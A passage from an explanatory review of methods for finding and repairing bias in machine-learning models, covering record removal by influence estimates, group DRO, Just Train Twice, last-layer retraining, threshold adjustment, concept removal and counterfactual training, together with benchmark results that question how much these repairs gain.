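On the credit data, Pradhan and colleagues compared the estimated effects of removing training records with the effects measured by retraining, for several models and fairness measures. A second-order influence function, which accounts for correlations within the removed subset, came close to the real effect, especially when removal changed the model little. Adding up the effects of individual records was less accurate. For the neural network on census data, even the second-order estimate was far too low. Gopher still found subsets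 whose removal reduced the bias, but users would need to retrain the model to learn by how much.

Retraining is practical when there are only a few candidates to test. For that network, retraining after one removal took more than 10 seconds, so someone could test a dozen suspicions in a few minutes. Gopher took about 1,800 seconds to prepare and 56 seconds to search. The estimates are worthwhile when there are thousands of candidates, as in the credit data, where descriptions of up to four conditions gave 13,625.

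A search that large can also find subsets whose removal helps only by chance. Gopher selects subsets by their effect on bias in the test data, and Pradhan and colleagues report the reductions on the same data. The credit dataset has only 1,000 people, so the reduction on fresh data might well be smaller than 55.2%.

The subset that best reflects the main problem can also rank low. In the census data, the income recorded for married people is their household's income, and more of the married people are men. Removing all married people, about 47% of the records, eliminated almost all of the bias. Gopher ranked this subset low because it is so large, although it matches the known flaw better than the top-ranked subsets do.

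Gopher can also propose changing records instead of deleting them. In the credit data, it proposed recording the older women as men under 45, which cut the bias by 42.0%. This may help an engineer see which columns matter, but using it as a repair would mean falsifying people's records.

In the clearest test of Gopher's approach, the researchers added poisoned records to the training data to make a model less accurate or less fair. A standard outlier detector found none of them. When the researchers grouped the training data into clusters and ranked the clusters by estimated influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the poisoned records.

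Influence functions need gradients, which decision trees lack. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) extends the search for the training records behind a group's errors to random forests, using techniques that make a trained model forget particular records.

### Removing records that hurt the worst-served group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, give up short descriptions and select records one by one. (Jain also led the work on failure directions.) Their method, D3M, uses an estimator called TRAK, which treats the network as a linear model built on its own gradients and averages the results over 100 trained models. TRAK gives each training record i a number τ for its effect on the model's confidence in the right answer for a test case. D3M averages these numbers within each group g to get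 τ(g)ᵢ, then combines the groups:

Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) · τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g)

where ℓ_g is the model's average loss on group g, so groups with higher losses count more. Suppose one group has a loss of 1.5 and the other 0.3. Their weights are then 77% and 23%. A record with an effect of −2 on the first group and +3 on the second scores about −0.84. D3M removes every record with a negative score and retrains.

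In one test, a model classified celebrities' faces as young or old, and its training data contained too many old men and young women. Balancing the groups meant removing 30,000 of the 50,000 images. D3M removed only about 10,000, though that is still a fifth of the data. The paper also gives the saving as "2.4×", which would mean 12,500 images were removed.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the shortcut.

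| Method | Group labels needed | Age | Blond hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Balancing by removal | Training and validation data | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| D3M | Validation data | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

Zewe reports in *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy* that the technique maintains overall accuracy. Average accuracy over the four age-and-sex groups rose from 78.0% to 81.1%, but only because the worst group improved. The average over the other three fell from 85.1% to 82.9%. On Waterbirds, the three groups other than the worst improved slightly.

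Many of the images with the most harmful scores had wrong labels. They were concentrated in groups such as young people labeled "gray hair", some of whom were platinum blond. Removing every image in the five worst groups is a rule that a person can read and check, but it gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 75.6% for selecting images to remove one by one.

### Working without group labels

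AUTO-D3M guesses the groups instead of using group labels, on the assumption that a neglected subgroup depends on different training images from the rest of the data. For each class, it builds a table of TRAK scores with a row for every validation image and a column for every training image. It finds the direction in which the rows differ most (the first principal component) and splits the validation images along it, so that 35% fall into the group with lower accuracy. D3M then uses the two parts as its groups.

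Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this can't protect every subgroup, a limit shared by audits of tabular data. AUTO-D3M works only if the model's predictions for the subgroup that matters depend on the training data in a distinctive way. For MultiNLI, the researchers inspected the components and chose one that separated sentences with negation from those without. They already knew that negation was the shortcut, so the 75.0% in the table doesn't show whether the method can find an unknown one.

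A better test used ImageNet, a large photo collection with no group labels. AUTO-D3M split pictures of tench, a fish, by whether a person was present, and pictures of cauliflower by whether it was cooked. After training images were removed and the model was retrained, accuracy on uncooked cauliflower rose from 63.6% to 79.4%, but accuracy on the harder group of tench pictures rose only from 78.1% to 80.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet as a whole barely changed. The group results are based on 50 test images per class, divided into two groups. Zewe reports that detecting unknown bias with the technique still requires intuition about which groups to look for.

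Signals that need less computation may work as well. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies a fixed disturbance to each training image and checks whether the prediction changes, which happens much more often for images that don't fit the shortcut. Rebalancing the training data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, about the same as AUTO-D3M. The method used no group labels, and computing the signal took only two runs of the model per image.

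### Changing weights and labels instead of deleting

Records can also be given less weight instead of being deleted. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates each record's influence on two groups and uses the estimates to choose weights between 0 (deletion) and 1, with limits on the loss of accuracy. Reweighting by group, by contrast, treats everyone in a group alike. Across seven datasets and four fairness measures, the version of IFFair with a separate weight for each record more than halved the gap between the groups in 19 of 28 cases.

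Other methods focus on labels. Adebayo and colleagues found that random label errors in either the training or the test data disturbed calibration more in the smallest group than in the largest. Errors in the test data can therefore make a sound model look biased, and anyone searching the training records would then be looking for the cause of a bias that does not exist.

They also flipped 10% to 30% of training labels and ranked records by how much each label affected a group's calibration. The top 50 records in this ranking included 10% to 40% more of the flipped labels than the top 50 from alternative methods. Ranking by training loss did badly, possibly because models can memorize wrong labels.

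In another test, with 20% of labels flipped, they automatically changed the labels of the top 20% of records and trained the model a little more. Calibration improved for every group, most for the smallest. Their proof that such relabelling can't worsen calibration applies to models whose loss has a single lowest point. But the method selects records by estimated influence, whether or not their labels are wrong, so better calibration on the test data doesn't prove that it corrected mistakes.

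Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, ask whether changing a few training labels would have changed the prediction for one person. Trying every set of 10 labels among 10,000 would take about 10³³ retrainings. Their method instead ranks training records by the weight a linear regression gives each label and by how similarly the network's neurons respond to the record and to the person. It then flips the labels of the top-ranked records one after another, retraining each time, until the prediction changes or it reaches a limit.

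In more than 1,100 test cases from seven datasets, this method worked better than influence functions, which were also slow. A rejected applicant could use the result to show that the decision depended on a handful of old judgments. Determining whether those judgments were biased would still require evidence from outside the dataset. A prediction near the threshold might also change after retraining on the unchanged data, which would be worth checking.

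### When deletion hides missing data

The main objection to deleting records is that it can make a dataset look balanced without adding information about the people it describes badly. For example, deleting other images from the Waterbirds training set would still leave only 56 images of its rarest group. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that adding suitable records could also reduce bias, but leave finding them to future work.

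*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits the difference in error between groups into three parts. The first arises when the type of model is too simple to fit both groups. The second can come from having too few records of one group, and more data would reduce it. The third is noise, meaning that the recorded inputs predict the outcome less well for one group, and reducing it may require measuring something new. If noise differs between groups, the only way to equalize their errors without new information is to make predictions worse than they could be.

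Gopher's top result for the credit data may be an example of this. The older people in the removed subsets were mostly good credit risks, and nothing suggests that their labels were wrong. Removing them probably narrows the gap by making the model less favourable to older applicants rather than better at judging younger ones. Pradhan and colleagues report the size of the gap but not each group's approval rate, which would show whether this happened.

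Correcting labels can work better than collecting more data. In the pacemaker example, correcting the six labels lowers the score to 0.40, while the hospital would need more than 40 additional X-rays of typical pacemaker patients, all correctly labelled, to bring it below 0.5. But if the labels had been right and the hospital had recorded too few pacemaker patients with normal hearts, there would be nothing to correct, and deleting the X-rays of enlarged hearts would leave the model with even fewer pacemaker patients to learn from.

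## Retraining and tuning once the affected group is known

Once a hospital knows that its system fails on pacemaker patients, it can repair the system without deleting any records. The standard methods change how much each record counts in training, refit part of the model, or move the decision threshold. Most need group labels. In this literature, a "group" usually means a combination of an attribute and a true label, so pacemaker patients with enlarged hearts and pacemaker patients with normal hearts are two groups. The split matters because a shortcut that helps the model on one group hurts it on the other.

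### Reweighting records

Reweighing, a method from 2012, gives each training record the weight

weight(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if the attribute and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 training X-rays, 100 of which show a pacemaker.

| Training X-rays | Number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
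| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Pacemaker, normal heart | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| No pacemaker, enlarged heart | 120 | 180 | 1.5 |
| No pacemaker, normal heart | 780 | 720 | 0.92 |

With these weights, 20% of the pacemaker X-rays count as showing an enlarged heart, the same as for the other X-rays, so a pacemaker alone no longer predicts an enlarged heart. This can overcorrect, because if 40% of pacemaker patients at the clinic do have enlarged hearts, the weighted data understate their risk. A common variant gives every group the same total weight instead.

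Fixed weights do little for a large neural network trained until it fits every record, because its loss is then close to zero in every group and stays close to zero when multiplied by a weight.

### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the weights follow the losses. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), looks for the model θ that minimizes the largest average loss of any group:

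min over θ of max over g of (average loss in group g)

Training keeps a weight q for each group. At each step it multiplies every weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then updates the model with each group's loss counted according to its weight. With two groups, η = 0.5 and invented losses, it goes like this:

| Step | Loss, A | Loss, B | New weight, A | New weight, B |
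| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

In step 1, A's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and B's becomes 0.5 × e^0.6 = 0.91. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60. They stop changing when the losses are equal.

Group DRO has the same problem as fixed weights if the network memorizes its training data. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by penalizing large parameters much more strongly or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data, in percent.

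| Training | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: group DRO | Blond hair: ordinary | Blond hair: group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Stopped early | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The penalty alone makes things worse, because when a model can't fit all the data, ordinary training makes it fit the smallest group poorly.

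Group DRO scored a few points higher than equal total weights for all groups on the two image datasets. The difference was larger on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task with negation as a shortcut, where group DRO scored 77.7%, equal weights 64.8% and ordinary training 66.4%. Some groups are harder to fit than others of the same size, and fixed weights don't account for this. Group DRO requires a group label for every training record.

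### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids labelling the training data. It trains an ordinary model for a short time, collects the training records that model gets wrong, and then trains a second model on all the data, with each of those records repeated many times. The idea is that a briefly trained model learns the shortcut first, so its errors are mostly records where the shortcut fails.

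That worked only roughly on Waterbirds. The error set contained 87.5% of the worst group, but only 19.1% of the error set belonged to that group, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Which particular images the error set contained hardly mattered, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues swapped each one for a random image from the same group.

JTT still needs group labels for validation data to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat its errors. Choosing these settings by worst-group accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on blond hair classification. Choosing them by average accuracy gave 62.5% and 40.6%, below the 72.6% and 47.2% of ordinary training. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough to reach 86.9%, but half as many gave 76.0%.

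### Refitting the last layer

A model that relies on a shortcut can still have learned the right features, although the methods above assume it hasn't. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by pasting the birds from Waterbirds onto plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a model trained on the original dataset, and from 38.4% to 94% for a model that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background. The networks had learned what the birds look like, but the last layer gave the background too much weight.

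Their repair, deep feature reweighting (DFR), follows from that:

1. Train the network normally.
2. Throw away the last layer, which turns the network's features into a class.
3. Take a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group, and fit a new last layer to it by logistic regression.

Step 3 takes minutes. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, as Kirichenko and colleagues report it.

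| Data | Ordinary | JTT | Group DRO | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| Blond hair | 46.9 (95.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 (92.1) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) | 70.1 (87.2) |
| Group labels needed | None | Validation | Training, validation | Validation |

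DFR needs real examples of every group. Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, tried generating examples instead. They asked ChatGPT for backgrounds where an object rarely appears, used CLIP to match the model's errors to those backgrounds, generated about five images per failure and refitted the last layer. They report accuracy gains of about 21% on hard subgroups across 40 models. This method comes about as close as any here to finding and fixing failures fully automatically, but it works on everyday objects that an image generator can draw. A generator trained without images of pacemakers in patients with normal hearts might well draw pacemakers only with abnormal hearts, which would reinforce the shortcut.

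### Separate thresholds

To adjust thresholds by group, a program calculates each group's false positive rate and sensitivity at every possible threshold. These pairs of rates form a curve for each group. The program then searches for a pair of rates that is achievable for every group.

Suppose that at a false positive rate of 10%, the system detects 80% of disease in group A and 60% in group B. No threshold raises B's detection rate to 80% without more false alarms, so equalized odds at that false positive rate requires lowering A's detection rate to 60%, which helps nobody in B. The program can do this by using the score for 71% of group A and flagging a random tenth of the rest.

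*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) explains the same limit geometrically and shows it in practice. With optimized thresholds, the fairness measure improved, but accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off subgroup. Equalizing sensitivity alone is less wasteful, because the program can lower B's threshold and catch more disease in that group, though this also causes more false alarms. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

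### Searching for a trade-off

Each of these methods has settings to choose, and so does ordinary training. Automatic tuning tries many combinations of settings and model types, measures accuracy and fairness for each, and discards every model that another one beats. Suppose it produces four:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 12 points |
| 2 | 88% | 5 points |
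| 3 | 87% | 7 points |
| 4 | 84% | 4 points |

Model 3 has lower accuracy and a larger gap than model 2, so the program drops it. The other three form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. Moving from model 1 to model 2 lowers accuracy by two points and narrows the gap by seven. Moving from model 2 to model 4 lowers accuracy by four more points and narrows the gap by only one more.

The right model can't be calculated from these numbers alone. A program can apply a rule, such as choosing the model whose largest shortfall from the ideal (90% accuracy, 4-point gap) is smallest, which gives model 2. But if someone weights a point of accuracy five times as heavily as a point of the gap, the same rule gives model 1. Choosing the weights is the decision about fairness, and the weights are easy to overlook in a configuration file.

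AutoML software automates building a whole system, from preparing the data to choosing the model. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) compares an accuracy-only version with one that includes fairness in the search. The paper leaves people to name the protected attributes and set the fairness targets, citing earlier work that considers full automation unfeasible because definitions of fairness are vague and sometimes conflict. *FairRF* (2026), which was tested against 26 other methods, searches random-forest settings and changes to the data together. It leaves to future work the task of helping stakeholders understand the resulting options. They seem to need that help badly, since Das and colleagues found that users of fairness software often don't know how to check the result after applying a repair and struggle to say what fairness means in their own case.

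### Does equal explanation stability mean fairer decisions?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, add explanations to the search. Their measure, group-level explanation stability disparity (GESD), asks whether one group's explanations are shakier than another's. For each person x, it averages the SHAP and LIME attributions into one list E(x). It then alters x slightly, by adding noise and replacing some features with a typical value, and measures how much the list changes:

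Δ(x) = average over altered copies x̃ of Σⱼ |Eⱼ(x) − Eⱼ(x̃)|

stability S(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

GESD = |average S in group 0 − average S in group 1|

If the attributions shift by 0.25 in total, stability is 0.8. If one group averages 0.80 and the other 0.75, GESD is 0.05.

Their framework, FEU (fairness, explainability, utility), uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for models with a small demographic parity gap, a small GESD and a high AUC. It varies only the learning rate, the length of training and a single threshold for everybody. To choose a model from the trade-off curve, the researchers weight AUC at 0.4 and the other two measures at 0.3 each. The table compares the result with plain reweighing.

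| Data | AUC: FEU | AUC: reweighing | Parity gap: FEU | Parity gap: reweighing | GESD: FEU | GESD: reweighing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Portuguese grades | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Maths grades | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

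Popoola and Sheppard conclude that FEU does better on fairness of outcomes, but it had the smallest parity gap on only one of four datasets when compared with all three methods they tested. Reweighing, which does not use explanations, matched or beat FEU on GESD on every dataset. This may be partly because FEU tuned a neural network, while reweighing used logistic regression, which has smoother behaviour to explain. This difference in models may also account for FEU's higher AUC.

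A bigger problem is that GESD can be zero for a model that openly discriminates. Suppose a lender's score is income minus 10 points for anyone in group B, and the two groups have the same size and the same incomes. The noise and the masking each shift the attributions equally in both groups, so GESD is zero even though the explanations show the penalty for being in group B. GESD can also be high for a model that treats both groups alike, if more of one group's cases lie where the model's output bends sharply.

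The result also depends on the explainer. On the recidivism data, a test for a difference in stability between groups gave p-values of 0.25 with SHAP and 0.008 with LIME for the FEU model, and 0.96 with SHAP and 0.01 with LIME for the reweighed model. Popoola and Sheppard take this as a reason to combine the two explainers, but it could equally be a sign that the measure picks up quirks of LIME.

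When explanations are less stable for some people than for others, those people are at a disadvantage if they want to contest a decision, because the explanation they get may be one that a trivial change in their file would alter. But this difference in stability isn't evidence about whether the decisions are fair.

### When plain training does as well

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the first comparison large enough to test the claims made for these repairs. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, four of them medical, and tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method. In the main test, no group labels were available, so methods that need groups treated each class as a group. The table shows some worst-group accuracies.

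| Method | Waterbirds | Blond hair | MIMIC-CXR X-rays | CheXpert X-rays | Average of 12 datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 69.1 | 57.6 | 68.6 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Reweighting | 71.9 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 73.7 | 63.6 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 | 64.5 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 75.8 | 66.2 |

On CheXpert, which has a severe class imbalance, most repairs in the table added more than 30 points. On MIMIC-CXR, which does not, they all did slightly worse than ordinary training. Yang and colleagues found that repairs helped with shortcuts and rare classes, but hardly helped when a kind of patient was rare in the training data, and not at all when it was missing.

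Some of the gain in worst-group accuracy comes from predicting the rare class more often, which can lower precision, and worst-group accuracy doesn't measure that. Yang and colleagues found that as worst-group accuracy went up, the lowest precision for any class tended to go down. In Liu and colleagues' results on the blond-hair task, ordinary training was right for 47.2% of blond men and 99.3% of other men. With the proportions in the training data, about 58% of the men it labelled blond would be blond. Group DRO was right for at least 88.9% of blond men. If its accuracy on other men fell to its overall average of 92.9%, only about 21% of the men it labelled blond would be blond. A clinical model with that precision would raise about four false alarms for every patient it correctly identified.

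The most careful recent comparison is by Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They used over 10,000 GPU hours to tune ordinary training and the bias-mitigation methods separately on seven image datasets, two of them of skin lesions. They then measured how each method affected the better-off and worse-off groups, compared with well-tuned ordinary training. The table counts datasets by their results on test data.

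| Method | Both groups gain | Only the worse-off gains | Both lose | Only the better-off gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random image distortions | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DFR | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that many repairs don't reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training, and that the choice of optimizer, learning rate and pretrained model matters more than people assume. They recommend RandAugment, a standard method that randomly rotates, recolours and otherwise alters the training images, because it helped both groups on every dataset. But on five of the seven datasets the better-off group gained more, which widened the accuracy gap, usually by a fraction of a point. RandAugment is therefore better suited to improving a model overall than to making it equally accurate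 for both groups.

The groups compared are also coarser than the ones these repairs were built for. The Waterbirds comparison is between all birds on water and all birds on land, so each group mixes easy and hard cases. DFR raised the worst group's accuracy only from 84.2% to 89.1%, while the score for equalized odds, which treats each kind of bird separately, rose from 66.5 to 97.8 out of 100. DFR still looks like a good choice for a known shortcut with labelled examples. The case for any special method is much weaker for differences between men and women or light and dark skin, where there may be no single shortcut to remove.

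Results on tabular data are similar. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports scores on five datasets for methods without group labels. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, averaged 72.9 overall and 46.0 in the worst group. JTT averaged 69.7 and 47.2, about three points lower overall and one point higher in the worst group.

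Ordinary training can also leave some groups with very low accuracy. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), an ordinary model predicting income had a worst-group accuracy of 0.08, and group DRO raised it to 0.56. The ordinary model's accuracy differed by more than 0.9 between groups defined by race and income, as would be expected if it predicted a low income for nearly everyone. Lowering its threshold for predicting a high income might have fixed much of the problem.

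### Gains that don't carry over

Most of these benchmarks test a repair on data from the same source as the data used to tune it, and even then the gains can disappear. In Tan and colleagues' study, DFR helped both groups on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in testing. DFR normally fits its last layer to validation data, so the validation results probably overstated its benefit. A hospital would be misled in the same way if it evaluated a repair on the cases used to make it.

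*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) states that the main methods now perform about equally on the standard benchmarks and that more tuning doesn't help. It therefore changes the small group between training and testing. In one test, none of the blond men in the training data wear glasses, while all of those in the test data do. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the same kind of change to test group DRO and DFR.

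When a system moves to another hospital or stays in use for years, the pacemakers it encounters may be newer models, fitted to different patients. There is no reason to expect a last layer fitted to 50 old pacemaker X-rays to handle them well. Thresholds chosen to equalize false positive rates can also stop working. If a new scanner raises the scores of healthy patients in one group, that group's false positive rate will rise and the rates will no longer be equal. The practical answer is to measure each group again after every move, which requires group labels at the new site too.

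### Levelling down

In five of seven cases, group DRO left both groups worse off than well-tuned ordinary training did. Philosophers call it "levelling down" when equality is reached by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone, and this is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Levelling down is hard to defend in medicine. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites a 2022 study of medical imaging in which methods that equalized performance between groups reduced it for all of them. Other repairs have only a weak effect. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026), a fairness penalty applied when software reconstructs a scan reduced bias by sex by a median of 16.5%, with only moderate effects on performance.

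On tabular data, by contrast, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Software Fairness Dilemma* that the worse-off group usually gained from repairs and the better-off group usually lost. They applied eight repairs to 32 tasks, such as predicting credit or income, each with one protected attribute and with a positive prediction as the favourable one. The table shows averages, in percent.

| Repair | Better-off: sensitivity | Better-off: false positives | Worse-off: sensitivity | Worse-off: false positives |
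| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.4 | 33.4 | 60.5 | 22.9 |
| Reweighing | 64.6 | 29.1 | 66.1 | 26.7 |
| Equalized-odds adjustment | 66.0 | 32.3 | 63.1 | 28.7 |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off and contrast it with the levelling down that others found in images and text. The contrast may arise partly because Chen and colleagues count more approvals as a benefit, even for people who don't qualify, while the image studies measure accuracy. The equalized-odds adjustment raised the worse-off group's sensitivity by about 2.5 points and its false-positive rate by almost 6, so accuracy for that group fell unless at least about 70% of its members qualify. Whether the group gained depends on whether unqualified applicants benefit from approval, as they might with a training course but not with a loan.

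Levelling down also happens in deployed systems. To settle a discrimination case, Meta changed how it delivers ads so that the audience would match the eligible population more closely. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the measured differences but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. Nothing in the settlement's measures prevented this.

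*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how a developer can rule out levelling down by combining equality with a baseline for each group. Chen and colleagues tried a cruder version, applying the best repair only to the worse-off group and keeping the original model for everyone else. This preserved the worse-off group's gains without any loss to the better-off group. On average, the overall approval rate was only 0.01 higher than when they applied the repair to everyone. But this approach requires using a different model depending on a person's race or sex, which invites the same legal challenge as separate thresholds.

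## Repairs guided by explanations, and how they compare with other repairs

The repairs in the last section use group labels but not the reason for a group's errors. A hospital that has learned its model relies on pacemakers can address that reliance directly by training the model to ignore the pixels where the device appears, removing the model's internal representation of pacemakers, or adding altered X-rays to the training data in which the pacemaker no longer goes with the diagnosis.

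### Penalizing the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the explanation into the training loss. Someone marks the irrelevant pixels of each training image in a mask A, with a 1 for irrelevant and a 0 for everything else. The network then minimizes

L = Σ −log(probability of the right class) + λ₁ Σ (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is the usual error. The second measures how strongly the log-probabilities ŷ of all classes k respond to each marked pixel x_d, so training penalizes any sensitivity in the marked region. The third keeps the parameters θ small.

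In one test, the researchers added a grey square to a corner of images of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55%, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Penalizing sensitivity to the squares restored accuracy to that level.

A developer can't choose λ₁ by validation accuracy if the validation images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. They found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

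Anyone who can mark the squares could also blank them out. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) think that removing a known shortcut from the data is simpler and more effective than penalizing the network for using it. A penalty does less harm if the mask is imprecise, because the network can still use a marked pixel that turns out to matter.

Tao and Shokri also found that the penalty rarely beat training on labels alone when training data were scarce. They trained models on 100 drawings to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. Average accuracy was 67.3% with labels alone and 60.5% with the penalty. Their own method, which trains the network's features to resemble those of the relevant region, reached 85.5%. They argue that a model discouraged from using one wrong reason may learn another. This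 is consistent with the digit result, where the network had one strong shortcut in a known place and an easy alternative.

### Removing a concept from inside the model

A shortcut such as a colour cast covers the whole image, so a mask can't isolate it. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) look for such shortcuts in the model's internal activity. Their method, class artifact compensation (ClArC), uses two sets of images from a single class, one with the unwanted concept and one without. One layer of the network turns each image into a list of numbers a, and the method finds the direction v that best separates the two sets. Because all the images come from one class, v doesn't capture differences between classes.

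The projective version, P-ClArC, then adds a step to the network that replaces a with

a′ = a − v · (v · (a − z))

where v has length 1 and z is the average of a over images without the concept. This gives every image the same amount of the concept and leaves all perpendicular directions alone.

Suppose a layer represents an X-ray by two numbers, heart size and pacemaker, and z is (0, 0). If v is (0, 1), an X-ray at (5, 4) moves to (5, 0), which removes the pacemaker and keeps the heart. But if v is estimated as (0.6, 0.8), an X-ray with a large heart and no pacemaker, at (5, 0), moves to (3.2, −2.4), which removes over a third of the evidence about the heart. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes the strong assumption that the model represents all other concepts at right angles to the unwanted one.

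A later version, RR-ClArC, retrains the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to the concept:

L = usual error + λ · (∇ₐf(a) · v)²

The term in brackets is how fast the output f changes as the concept gets stronger. This resembles the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues, but applies to a direction inside the network.

### Correcting the model with counterfactuals

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) starts with a model that counts egg follicles in rat ovary tissue. Toxicologists need these counts to test chemicals. Pathologists tell growing follicles from primordial ones by the layers of cells around the egg. Heat maps suggested that the model wasn't using these layers, but didn't show what it was using.

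The researchers then trained a second classifier on cut-out follicles and generated counterfactuals for it. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the generator made it bigger. Growing follicles are usually bigger, so size was a shortcut, at least for this second classifier.

Their repair, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works like this:

1. Generate a changed version of each image that the model puts in the other class.
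2. Ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the changed image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain, and repeat if necessary.

For the pacemaker model, the generator might add a pacemaker to an X-ray of a normal heart. The model then predicts an enlarged heart, but the teacher still labels the heart as normal. The edited X-ray goes into the training data as a normal heart with a pacemaker, the kind of case missing from the hospital's data. The teacher doesn't need to identify pacemakers as the problem.

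CFKD also has its own measure for choosing a model without group labels, called "feedback accuracy". This is the share of counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the class changed, and it should rise as the model stops using the shortcut.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), CFKD worked on two datasets with no exceptions to the shortcut, even though a generator trained on biased images might be unable to produce the missing cases. It probably worked because the generator only had to alter a background or a watermark in an existing image. The results depended heavily on the choice of generator. On tissue images with a cancer label, the team's own generator raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three others left it unchanged or lowered it.

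### The comparison by Delzer and Bender

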